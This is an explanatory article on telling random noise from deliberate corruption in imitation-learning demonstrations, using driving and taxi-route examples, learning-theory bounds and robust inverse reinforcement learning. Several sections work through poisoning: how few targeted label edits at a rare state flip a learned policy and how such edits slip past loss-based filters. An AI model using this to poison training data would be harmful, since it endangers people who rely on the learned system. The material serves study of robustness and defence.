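# Detecting random noise in imitation-learning demonstrations, and how it differs from deliberate corruption

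## What a demonstration dataset is and how it goes wrong

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying records of someone else acting, called demonstrations. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where a person can easily demonstrate a grasp but it is hard to write down a numerical reward that produces good grasping. Similarly, many people can drive round a wet roundabout while a computer records them, but nobody has a formula that scores every possible manoeuvre there.

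Driving is also one of the oldest uses. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and was trained to match the direction the human driver was steering at that moment. About five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train it. Researchers still train driving systems this way, on far more data. *LEAD* (2025) does so in CARLA, a driving simulator. L2D (Learning to Drive), a dataset the company Yaak announced in 2025, contains driving on real roads. According to Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, the recordings come from 60 electric cars that driving schools in 30 German cities operated over three years.

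A *state* is what the system can observe at one moment. In L2D, it consists of six camera images plus readings such as speed and position. An *action* is what the driver did at that moment with the steering wheel and pedals. L2D has ten samples a second, so one minute of driving gives 600 state-action pairs. The whole sequence, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, is a demonstration, also called a trajectory. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Nobody has written down the human driver's policy, and a car that learns from the demonstrations has to acquire its own.

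(Strictly, six camera images are only part of the state of the road. A driver who brakes for a cyclist whom no camera caught has driven well and still left a confusing record. *LEAD* tackles a version of this problem by bringing the expert's supervision into line with what the learner can observe.)

### Copying actions, or inferring goals

Behaviour cloning is the direct method. It turns imitation into supervised learning: given the state, predict the action that the demonstrator took. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write the usual objective as

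π̂ = arg min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ −log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs and Π is the set of policies that the model can represent. Each term is a penalty. A policy that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs about 0.1, and a policy that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the action was a good idea. Suppose that in a hundred near-identical frames the recorded driver steered left 95 times and right 5 times. A flexible enough model minimises the penalty by steering right with probability 0.05, whether those five right turns were sensible or were slips.

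Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that the driver seems to be maximising (some mixture of staying in lane, keeping a distance and getting there), then looks for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. Many rewards can explain the same driving. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the driver's. Researchers therefore add a tie-breaking principle, often maximum entropy, which selects the least committed model that still matches the demonstrations. The method usually needs a simulator as well. *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, compares its own cloning method with three inverse methods on toy control problems. Those three drew 5,000 simulated samples in each of 300 rounds, 1.5 million in all. Inferring goals also doesn't protect against bad recordings.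 If a driver always tailgates, the algorithm will probably infer that the driver prefers short gaps.

### How a small mistake grows

A policy that drives a car affects its own future inputs, unlike a model in ordinary supervised learning, whose wrong predictions don't change the next input. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this feedback lets errors compound.

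If the learner steers slightly too far right on a bend, the next camera frame might show the car half a metre off centre. The recordings contain few frames like that because the human driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the policy's output there is closer to a guess. A bad guess takes the car further off centre, where the recordings contain even fewer frames. This mismatch between the states in the recordings and the states the learner meets is called *covariate shift*. Pomerleau foresaw with ALVINN that a person who steers down the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 extra views from a misplaced van, and corrected the steering direction for each.

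Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step on states like those in the recordings, and the task lasts T steps. If an error didn't affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be εT. But in the worst case, the first error puts the car in a state where every later action is also wrong. An error at any of the T steps can then lead to up to T errors, so the expected total can reach the order of εT². For a one-minute drive with T = 600 and ε = 0.001, εT is 0.6 errors and εT² is 360.

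That is an upper bound, and real systems often do much better. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective above can avoid the dependence on task length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies is not too complex. Their main analysis also assumes that the class contains the demonstrator's own policy. However, the theorem bounds only the gap between the learner and the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator may be any policy, good or bad, so a learner that perfectly reproduces a dangerous driver still satisfies the guarantee.

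### Three sources of bad data

Recordings can depart from good driving for quite different reasons.

*Random noise* is error that occurs by chance, without regard to its effect on the learner. For example, a driver's hand slips and the van points at the verge for half a second. Pomerleau had to handle such slips in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, where ALVINN trained on a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 old ones with new ones every cycle. Ten of the discards were the examples that the network already fitted best, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the curves. Used alone, this rule slowly fills the store with mistakes, because the network keeps fitting momentary wrong turns of the wheel badly. Pomerleau therefore picked the other five discards at random. The image-shifting trick also turned one slip of the hand into fifteen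 wrong examples, all derived from the same bad steering direction, so errors that begin by chance are not always independent when they reach the learner.

*Consistent error* is systematic but unintentional. For example, a driver who believes that stop signs on empty roads are optional rolls through every one, so the recordings agree with each other even though all of them are wrong. Inexperience can produce the same pattern, and L2D deliberately includes a good deal of it. Part of the dataset comes from learner drivers with 10 to 50 hours behind the wheel, and one published clip shows jerky steering to keep out of an oncoming truck's lane. Yaak uses the driver's identity to separate these recordings from those of instructors, whose driving it counts as free of mistakes. Without such a label, someone has to find the bad recordings from their contents.

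*Deliberate corruption*, or poisoning, is done by someone who wants the learner to misbehave. For example, someone with access to the fleet's storage could replace "brake" with "accelerate" in every frame that shows one particular junction. A subtler saboteur might plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Liu and colleagues observe that a recording system can contaminate data by accident or on purpose. Their formal definition covers the worst case, in which an adversary overwrites any fraction of the state-action pairs below half with arbitrary values. A method that withstands this also withstands chance errors at the same rate, because the arbitrary values could be random noise.

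These categories describe causes, but a filter can only use the recorded data. A driver who ignores stop signs and a saboteur who edits the stops out could leave nearly identical data. But the saboteur can find out how the filter works and choose edits that pass it, while the driver's habit doesn't change in response to the filter.

### Wrong in the file, or wrong on the road

An error from any of the three causes can affect only the record or the driving itself. For example, the driver may steer straight while a faulty sensor records "hard left", and the next frame shows the car still in the middle of its lane. The states still come from good driving, but one of them has a false label. If the driver really does turn hard left, the error was *executed*, so the car moves and every later frame reflects it.

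Random, systematic and deliberate errors can each occur in the driving itself or only in the recorded data. For example, a steering sensor mounted three degrees out of alignment adds a consistent error to the data even when the driver steers correctly, and a saboteur might drive badly on purpose instead of editing the data.

A reasonable model of how the car moves could in principle expose a false label, because the label doesn't match what the car does next. The same check would miss an executed error, since the car really did respond to that action. An executed error still has some value as training data if the driver then corrects it well, because it records the recovery that ALVINN's careful driver never showed. Without a correction, it only adds examples of driving off the road.

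Theorists have begun to treat the two forms separately. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a noisy expert as the mixture

π*_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν,

so that at each step the action comes from the good policy π* with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution ν with probability η. In their offline setting the learner receives trajectories that this noisy expert actually carried out, and the errors shape the states. In their online setting the learner does the driving, and the noisy expert only labels the states along the way. A wrong label there has no effect on the path that the car has already taken. The definition from Liu and colleagues sits on the file side of the line, since their adversary edits pairs after the expert has produced them.

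### The claim of 2021, and the word "adversarial"

Hussein and colleagues studied robots that learn household tasks from a handful of demonstrations. In their 2021 survey of related work, they set aside several earlier methods for noisy data because, they wrote, "limited random noise in demonstrations is different from adversarial demonstrations", which "always lead to a potentially unsafe policy". They gave no argument for the distinction there.

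There is no adversary in their paper, despite the word "adversarial". Its introduction describes experts who inadvertently provide unsafe demonstrations, and names fatigue and a lack of knowledge of robotics or programming as contributing causes. The word "always" fits lack of knowledge better than fatigue. Someone who misunderstands the task will get it wrong the same way every time, but a tired driver lapses now and then, which looks a lot like random noise. Their simulated tests were harsher than either. In Mountain Car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, they replaced each action of a good policy with its opposite and let the opposite action generate the next state. In the terms above, this is a completely consistent executed error.

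Other uses of the word "adversarial" add to the confusion. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, defined an adversarial demonstration as any that does not follow the optimal policy. Taken literally, that includes a recording with a single random slip, so the definition no longer distinguishes adversarial demonstrations from noisy ones. In titles such as *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), "adversarial" refers to training two networks against each other, not to bad data. It is safer to write "consistent error" where nobody intended harm and "deliberate corruption" where somebody did, and to use "adversarial" only with a note of which one an author means.

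Even with the vocabulary settled, the 2021 sentence changes both the amount and the kind of error, because it compares *limited* random noise with demonstrations that are *always* systematically wrong. A small amount of one kind of error will usually do less damage than a large amount of another. Testing whether the direction of the errors itself matters requires holding the noise rate fixed and comparing errors that scatter with errors that all point the same way.

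## Why aimed errors do more harm than scattered ones

Suppose a driving dataset contains 10,000 state-action pairs, and the driver always chooses one of five actions: brake, accelerate, coast, steer left or steer right. One of the states is a blind corner where the car has to brake. It appears in 50 pairs, all of which correctly record "brake". In each state, the learner copies the action recorded most often for that state.

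Suppose random noise replaces 5% of the actions, each with one of the four wrong ones. Only about 2.5 of the 500 errors will fall at the blind corner, and those will usually differ from each other. The 50 pairs there might include 48 for braking, one for coasting and one for steering left, so the car still brakes. For it to do anything else, at least 25 of the 50 pairs would have to be wrong, and at a 5% error rate the probability of that is below one in a billion billion.

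A saboteur who can edit the file needs far fewer errors. Changing 26 of the 50 labels to "accelerate" leaves 24 for braking, so the car speeds up into the corner. Those 26 edits are 0.26% of the dataset, about one-nineteenth as many as the random errors that had no effect. A saboteur who can only add pairs needs 51, because the 50 correct ones remain in the dataset.

(Copying the most frequent action is kind to noisy data. A policy that samples its actions in proportion to the recordings would fail to brake about 5% of the time after the random errors, and 52% of the time after the edits.)

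### How many errors a majority can absorb

Let η be the noise rate in one state and k the number of actions. The right action keeps a share of 1 − η. If the errors spread evenly over the other k − 1 actions, each of those gets η/(k − 1), so the right action stays the most frequent as long as

1 − η > η/(k − 1), or equivalently η < (k − 1)/k.

With five actions and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the limit is 80%. At a noise rate of 70%, for instance, braking still has 30% of the pairs and each wrong action has 17.5%. If every error falls on the same wrong action, the condition becomes 1 − η > η and the limit drops to 50%. With only two actions, the limit is 50% in both cases because there is only one wrong action.

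These limits hold for large counts. With fewer recordings and a noise rate near the limit, chance can decide which action is recorded most often. At a 75% noise rate, 50 visits to the corner give an average of 12.5 recordings of braking and 9.4 of each of the four wrong actions, so one of the wrong actions will often be recorded more times than braking.

The η in these formulas is the noise rate at the corner. The saboteur's 26 edits raise it to 52% but barely change the rate for the whole dataset. The following table shows how many wrong labels it takes to change the decision at the corner, depending on where they fall and whether they agree.

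| | All "accelerate" | Spread evenly over the four wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Placed at the corner | 26 | 41 |
| Placed at random in the dataset | about 5,000 | about 8,000 |

Having the errors agree on one wrong action reduces the number by a factor of about 1.6, and choosing the state where they occur reduces it by a factor of nearly 200. The second factor is large because the corner makes up one two-hundredth of the data, and that factor would be larger for a rarer state.

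A saboteur can also make the edits look normal. Many filters flag a pair when the learned policy gives the recorded action a low probability. After the random errors, a stray "coast" at the corner has a probability of roughly 0.0125, so its penalty under the behaviour-cloning objective is about 4.4, against 0.05 for "brake", and the wrong pairs stand out. After the 26 edits, "accelerate" has a probability of 0.52 and a penalty of 0.65, while "brake" has a penalty of 0.73. A filter that drops the worst-fitting pairs would now remove the correct pairs first. *USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) proposes a method that treats badly fitting pairs as probable errors, and states that the method assumes correct labels are in the majority.

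Scattered errors don't have this protection. In a small grid world, Hussein and colleagues found that their filter could pick out demonstrations made of random actions even when these outnumbered the correct ones. The check described earlier, which compares labels with the car's motion, could still catch the saboteur's labels unless the saboteur also edits the later frames.

### Steering angles and averages

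When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, a learner that minimises squared error outputs the average of the recorded angles in each state. Each recorded angle is the correct angle plus an error. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of n recordings typically misses the correct angle by about σ/√n. With σ = 10 degrees, that is 1.4 degrees for 50 recordings and 0.14 degrees for 5,000.

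The error from a constant shift doesn't shrink as n grows. The sensor from the previous section, mounted three degrees out of alignment, leaves the learner three degrees off whether it trains on 50 frames or five million. If only a share p of the recordings is shifted by b degrees, the average moves by pb, again regardless of n.

A saboteur who can write any value can shift an average by changing a single recording. If one of 50 recordings is wrong by 500 degrees, the average moves by 10 degrees. A simple range check would catch that value, but it would probably pass 50 recordings that are each wrong by 10 degrees in the same direction, which move the average just as far. Robust averages such as median-of-means, which a later section describes, limit the damage from a few extreme values, but they can't remove an error that all the recordings share.

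Current benchmarks often use noise that averages out. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), the random attack on actions adds a number drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. A learner could do well on that test and still have no defence against the misaligned sensor. Averaging also needs plenty of data. *ADG* (2025) includes tests on 10% and 1% of the standard datasets because earlier work found that corruption does more harm when data is scarce. By the square-root rule, keeping a tenth of the recordings makes the leftover noise about 3.2 times as large.

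There is an important exception: zero-mean noise in the recorded *states* can cause a lasting bias. Suppose the right steering correction is proportional to the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the recorded distances are noisy. A straight-line fit will then be too shallow by the factor

variance of the true distances / (variance of the true distances + variance of the noise),

and more data doesn't help. If 30% of the distances have uniform noise of up to one standard deviation, the slope comes out about 9% too low, and the car is slow to return to the centre. Nobody aimed these errors, but their effect has a direction.

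### What learning theory proves

Theorists worked out a general version of this contrast for yes-or-no rules, such as whether to brake. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong in less than a fraction ε of new cases. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied *random classification noise*, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. Their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

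To see why this works, take a rule that is truly wrong in a share d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label has flipped. The total rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η. A rule with error ε disagrees at rate η + ε(1 − 2η). The noise therefore narrows the gap between them by the factor 1 − 2η, but the correct rule stays ahead. Because sampling error falls only as 1/√n, detecting the narrower gap takes more examples by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 1.23 at 5% noise, 4 at 25% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels are coin tosses and no amount of data helps. (The guarantee concerns data, not computing time. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even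 for simple kinds of rule.)

The argument depends on the noise rate being the same everywhere. Angluin and Laird give an example of what happens otherwise, with two possible cases, *a* and *b*, where the right answer to both is yes. Case *a* makes up 10% of the examples and its labels are wrong 60% of the time; case *b* makes up 90% and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%, still under half. But the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the rule "no to *a*, yes to *b*" disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses the wrong rule. As in the blind corner example, wrong labels outnumber correct ones in a rare case, but here the errors arise by chance.

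*Malicious noise* is much harsher. With probability η, an adversary gets to replace an example with anything at all, and this adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of cases and the internal state of the learner. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class of rules, learning is possible only if

η < ε/(1 + ε).

The limit is 9.1% for a 10% error target and 0.99% for a 1% target. More data or computing power doesn't change it.

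The proof builds two situations that no learner can tell apart. In driving terms, suppose two candidate rules agree about red lights and open road but disagree about two rare places. Rule A requires braking at the blind corner and not at a disused level crossing, and rule B requires the opposite. Now look only at the examples labelled "brake":

- If rule A is true, a share ε of the honest examples shows the corner and the rest show red lights. At every opportunity, the adversary submits the crossing. The learner sees the corner at rate (1 − η)ε and the crossing at rate η.
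- If rule B is true, the honest examples show the crossing instead, and the adversary submits the corner. The learner sees the crossing at rate (1 − η)ε and the corner at rate η.

The two streams are identical when η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to η = ε/(1 + ε). The same method works for the examples labelled "don't brake". The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misses the error target. The adversary only has to submit the same example every time.

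A learner that wants at most 1% error can handle 5% random classification noise with about a quarter more data, but 5% malicious noise makes that goal impossible. The two kinds of noise differ in more than aim, because a malicious adversary can change the situation as well as the label, and can submit situations that never occur in reality. Kearns and Li call classification noise benign because the situations still come from the natural distribution. They also show that a learner can reach a target error of ε despite malicious noise if the noise rate is below ε/4. Given enough examples, it can do so by choosing a rule that has close to the fewest disagreements with them.

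Unlike the saboteur at the corner, the malicious adversary can't choose which examples to replace, because they are selected at random. If the saboteur had to overwrite randomly selected pairs, hardly any would come from the corner, so nearly all 50 honest pairs there would survive and it would need about 50 false ones to match them. The same equation gives this number when ε is 0.005, the corner's share of the data. A saboteur that can choose which pairs to overwrite needs only 26.

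Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this difference in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* Their "nasty" adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. They proved that nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise for efficient algorithms if the learner must cope with every possible distribution of cases. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between the noise rates they can tolerate can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, so that a "yes" and a "no" for the same case cancel out, the gap is at most about a factor of two. With two actions, a learner that follows the majority in each state is one such algorithm.

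### Tests at a fixed noise rate

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison close to the one needed to test the 2021 claim. They corrupted 30% of the data for three simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or hop, then trained several algorithms on it, including behaviour cloning. Their random corruption added noise. For the aimed corruption, they computed harmful changes using a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) still uses much the same method.

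The table gives behaviour cloning scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The "unaltered" scores come from runs in which only the rewards were wrong, and behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards.

| Task | Actions unaltered | Random changes to actions | Aimed changes to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 36.2 | 14.0 |
| Walker2d | 16.0 | 18.1 | 5.4 |
| Hopper | 19.5 | 22.8 | 15.5 |

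Random changes did not measurably lower the average score, while aimed changes cut it by about half. The paper's main figures for behaviour cloning show a smaller difference, with an average loss of 0.4% under random corruption and 13.4% under aimed corruption. But those averages include results from corrupting rewards and next states, which behaviour cloning does not use.

The comparison is not perfectly matched, because an attack that searches for the most harmful change tends to make the largest change allowed, while random noise is usually much smaller. Some of the difference in harm therefore probably comes from the size of the errors rather than their direction. The attack also has to suit the learner. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the observations instead of the actions, behaviour cloning did no worse under aimed corruption than under random corruption (34.5 against 33.4 on HalfCheetah,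 for example). One likely reason is that the attack targeted a value function, which behaviour cloning doesn't have.

Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that the 80% and 50% limits are too high for neural networks. They used behaviour cloning to train networks on LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using four possible actions. The average score was about 177 at 20% noise, 38 at 30% and −72 at 40%, although by the counting argument evenly spread errors should be harmless up to a rate of 75%. The spacecraft rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so the network has to learn from similar states, where the right action may differ. Errors also add up over a flight, as a later section discusses.

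Yu and colleagues also tested noise that depends on the state, so that some states have more errors than others and certain wrong actions are more likely in certain states. At noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, scores were lower than with evenly spread noise, falling to −160 at 40%. The lower scores fit the theory, but results varied a lot between the five runs in each condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

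Errors that agreed on one wrong action didn't always do more harm than scattered ones. In three Atari games, Yu and colleagues compared evenly spread errors with errors that always replaced a given action with the same other action. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy against a network that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy scored higher with the concentrated errors in five of six comparisons. Yu and colleagues describe the substitute as a very similar action, and confusing two similar actions may do little harm. A saboteur would choose a more harmful substitute, such as accelerating instead of braking.

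### Worst case and expected harm

Random noise can still be the bigger problem for some datasets. It affects almost every recording, whereas sabotage requires someone with access to the data, a motive and some knowledge of the task. Suppose, for illustration, that random noise is certain and does 1 unit of damage, while sabotage does 100 units but has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The expected damage from sabotage is then 0.1 units, a tenth of the damage from noise.

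Everyday noise can also come from trying to save money. Yu and colleagues consider a company that already has video of expert driving and hires amateurs to label each image "continue", "left", "straight" or "right". The amateurs make mistakes where the images are confusing, such as at intersections. Yu and colleagues model these mistakes as independent of the state. That seems too optimistic, because an error that is more likely at an intersection depends on the state. Honest mistakes are more common in difficult places, and several people may well make the same one.

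This makes it harder to draw a sharp line between innocent and hostile errors. A driver who never brakes at blind corners means no harm, but produces 50 wrong pairs out of 50, all with the same error and all in a dangerous place. In the counting argument, that is worse than the saboteur's 26. Hussein and colleagues were right to separate limited random noise from demonstrations that are always wrong, but the difference lies in how the errors are arranged, which need not be deliberate.

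Kearns and Li had another reason to plan for the worst case even where nobody is hostile. Faulty hardware can corrupt data unpredictably, including in bursts, and they saw little justification for assuming that such errors have a convenient form. But worst-case planning can be very pessimistic. An engineer who treated every error as malicious would reject a dataset with 5% random slips for any task that needs 99% accuracy, even though a modest amount of extra data might be enough. A company that records its own drivers on a closed system can reasonably worry more about slips and bad habits, while one that trains on recordings uploaded by strangers has to take the 26 edits seriously.

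## Taxi routes: finding the few unreliable actions

A taxi company's GPS records show which road each driver took at each junction, so they serve as demonstrations of how to cross a city. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a cost for every stretch of road from those choices, reflecting factors such as speed limits and safety. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, pointed out that some drivers will distort the result, because new drivers know the roads poorly and a few experienced ones take detours on purpose to raise the fare. Those trips are usually unlabeled, so the paper's method infers which choices are unreliable while it learns from the rest. It assumes *sparse noise*, meaning that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few may be badly wrong.

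### How far to trust each turn

Let Q(s,a) be the total reward that a driver can expect after taking action a in state s and driving optimally from then on. For a taxi, this is minus the cost of the rest of the trip. The method assumes that the driver picks action a with probability

P(a|s, α; R) = exp(α Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the driver, and R is the reward function that determines Q. This formula is a softmax. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the choice.

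Suppose three roads lead out of a junction, and the rest of the trip costs 4, 6 or 9 depending on the road. With α = 1, the driver takes them with probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.6%. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 41%, 34% and 25%, and with α = 0 all three roads are equally likely.

Suppose the GPS trace shows the driver taking the third road. If α is 1, that choice is very unlikely under the current costs, and lowering that road's cost would improve the fit considerably. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the chosen road's Q is α(1 − P), which is 0.99 here. If α is 0.1, the slope is 0.075, so this turn affects the estimated costs about 13 times less, and if α is 0, it has no effect.

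An earlier Bayesian method by Ramachandran and Amir used one known α for the whole dataset. Zheng and colleagues inferred a separate α for each state-action pair from the data. A single setting is still common. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), standard inverse reinforcement learning typically treats all demonstrations as equally informative. The robot in that work uses different settings for two batches of demonstrations because it asked the person to attend to particular features in the second. A taxi company has no such record of which trips to trust more.

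### A prior with a sharp peak and a long tail

If distrust cost nothing, the method could dismiss any action that didn't fit. It therefore needs a prior, which is a distribution over α chosen before looking at the data. For sparse noise, the prior should favour values close to 1 but leave real room for a few near 0. Zheng and colleagues found no well-known distribution between 0 and 1 with that shape, so they substituted

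α = exp(−γ²)

and put the prior on γ, which can be any real number. A γ of 0 gives full reliability, a γ of 1 or −1 gives 0.37, and a γ of 2 or −2 gives 0.02. For the prior they chose the Laplace distribution,

P(γ) = (β²/2) exp(−β²|γ|),

which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. A larger β² makes the tails thinner.

The penalty for treating an action as unreliable is the drop in log P(γ) as γ moves away from zero. Under the Laplace prior this penalty is β²|γ|, while under a Gaussian prior it grows with γ². The table compares the two penalties, using β² = 1.5 as in the experiments and a Gaussian with the same height at zero as the Laplace prior.

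| Reliability α | Size of γ | Cost under Laplace prior | Cost under Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 2.28 | 4.07 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 3.22 | 8.14 |

The Laplace prior penalizes slight distrust more than the Gaussian prior does, and strong distrust much less. The method therefore tends to leave slightly imperfect driving alone and to discount a terrible turn heavily. Before any data comes in, the chance that α is below 0.1 is about 10% under the Laplace prior and 0.4% under the Gaussian.

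For the driver who took the third road, the best trade-off between fit and cost puts α at about 0.17 with the Laplace prior and 0.43 with the Gaussian. The bad turn then pulls on the estimated road costs about three times as hard under the Gaussian. (This arithmetic leaves out two details. The method averages over γ instead of taking the single best value, and in the experiments Zheng and colleagues halved the weight of the prior.)

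### Estimating costs and reliabilities in turn

The road costs determine which actions look unreliable, and the reliabilities determine how much each action counts towards the costs. The method deals with this circularity by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that updates each in turn:

1. Start with a guess at the road costs, and work out the optimal policy and the Q values for it.
2. For each recorded action, infer which values of γ are plausible given those costs and the prior, and compute the expected α.
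3. Estimate the costs again, with less weight on the actions that have a low α.
4. Return to step 2 with the new costs, and stop when they no longer change.

Suppose nine drivers take a tunnel and one takes a long detour. The first estimate of the costs is fitted to all ten drivers, so it gives the tunnel only a somewhat lower cost than the detour. That is enough to make the detour look unlikely, so its α falls. In the next round the detour counts for less, so the tunnel's estimated cost drops further relative to the detour's, and the detour's α falls again.

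Step 2 has no exact solution. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the Laplace distribution as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, which let them approximate the answer by sampling. This approximation took fewer than 80 samples on average, and usually fewer than ten rounds per action. For step 3, they used a random walk through possible reward functions and averaged the ones it visited.

A low α means only that the current costs explain an action badly. A driver who takes a longer route to avoid an accident has made a good choice, but that choice will look unreliable too if the model has no information about the accident.

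### Grid worlds and Shenzhen taxis

The first experiment used grid worlds, in which each cell has a random penalty and an agent has to reach an exit with the lowest total penalty. Zheng and colleagues simulated many agents and made a random 10% of the trajectories unreliable, with α drawn from Beta(10,90). For the other 90%, they drew α from Beta(90,10). The two distributions have means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so they hardly overlap.

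The paper compares three versions of the method: one with the Laplace prior, one with the matched Gaussian prior, and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which has no noise model and treats every action as fully reliable. It measures the error in the recovered costs, how well the learned policy ranked the available moves, and how well the inferred reliabilities separated reliable from unreliable trajectories. The last measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reliable trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreliable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The paper plots the scores instead of listing them. The Laplace version did best on every measure, and the method without a noise model did poorly on all of them.

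This was a favourable test, because the data came from the same softmax that the method uses to model it. Zheng and colleagues also made detection easier by assigning one α to each trajectory. This lets evidence from all the moves add up, so the result doesn't show how well the method picks out a single bad action in an otherwise good trip. Every α was also positive, so even the unreliable agents leaned slightly towards the better moves.

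The second experiment used real data from over 3,000 taxi trips in an area of Shenzhen, China, with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues held back 15% of the trips, all with passengers, for testing. In the training data, 10% of the trips (roughly 250) were anomalous, meaning the taxi was either empty or making an obvious detour that a person had labelled.

Nobody knows the true cost of a road segment, so each model was tested on how well it predicted the routes in the held-back trips. With the Laplace prior, the negative log-likelihoods clustered around 0.04, which means an average probability of about 96% for the road the driver took. Some of those choices were probably easy, since many road segments have only one sensible continuation, but the other two methods did worse on the same choices. The Laplace version was also best at identifying empty taxis on four different days, though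 again the AUC values appear only in a graph.

The driver of an empty taxi wants to find a passenger quickly and may be doing that very well, so the driver's actions aren't random mistakes. Zheng and colleagues counted these trips as anomalous because the drivers had a different goal from the one the researchers wanted to learn. The taxi experiment therefore also tested the method on systematic behaviour, although this made up only a small minority of the data.

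### Drivers who cheat their passengers

Fraudulent detours are common enough to matter. *iBOAT* compares each taxi trip with the usual routes at that time. It found about 43,800 anomalous trips by 7,600 taxis in one month, and its developers concluded that most were deliberate fraud by greedy drivers. Liu, Ni and Krishnan, in *Fraud detection from Taxis' driving behaviors*, describe overcharging for the actual distance as one of the major frauds in the taxi business.

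These drivers act deliberately, but their target is the passenger. They gain nothing if a route-planning algorithm learns the wrong road costs, and most have probably never thought about such an algorithm. For the learner, a habitual detour is a consistent error that always makes the route longer than normal, because a detour has to be longer to earn extra money.

Someone who wanted to mislead the learner could avoid that sign. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also showed that, under reasonable conditions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour, so an honest driver's odd habits need not cause large errors. But a saboteur can look for the small biases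 that do, and small deviations are the least likely to be judged unreliable under the Laplace prior. The method's success with Shenzhen's detours is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle sabotage.

### When the unreliable drivers agree

Suppose the data contains 100 trips from an airport to a station. Honest drivers take the tunnel, and fraudulent ones all take the same ring road. Suppose also that each trip that fits the estimated costs adds 0.1 to the total penalty, and each trip the method has to distrust adds 3.

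With 10 fraudulent trips, the penalty is 39 for costs that favor the tunnel and 271 for costs that favor the ring road, so the method chooses the tunnel. With 60 fraudulent trips, the penalties are 184 for the tunnel and 126 for the ring road, so the method chooses the ring road and marks the 40 honest drivers as unreliable. If those 60 trips had been split evenly over six different detours, each detour would explain only 10 trips and have a penalty of 271, so the method would still choose the tunnel, with its penalty of 184.

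Inferring costs does offer some protection that a majority vote in each state lacks. When an honest driver passes the turning for the ring road without taking it, that is evidence that the ring road has a high cost. A road that only fraudulent drivers use can therefore still get a high cost. In parts of the city where honest drivers never go, that evidence is missing, and a few consistent detours could determine the estimate.

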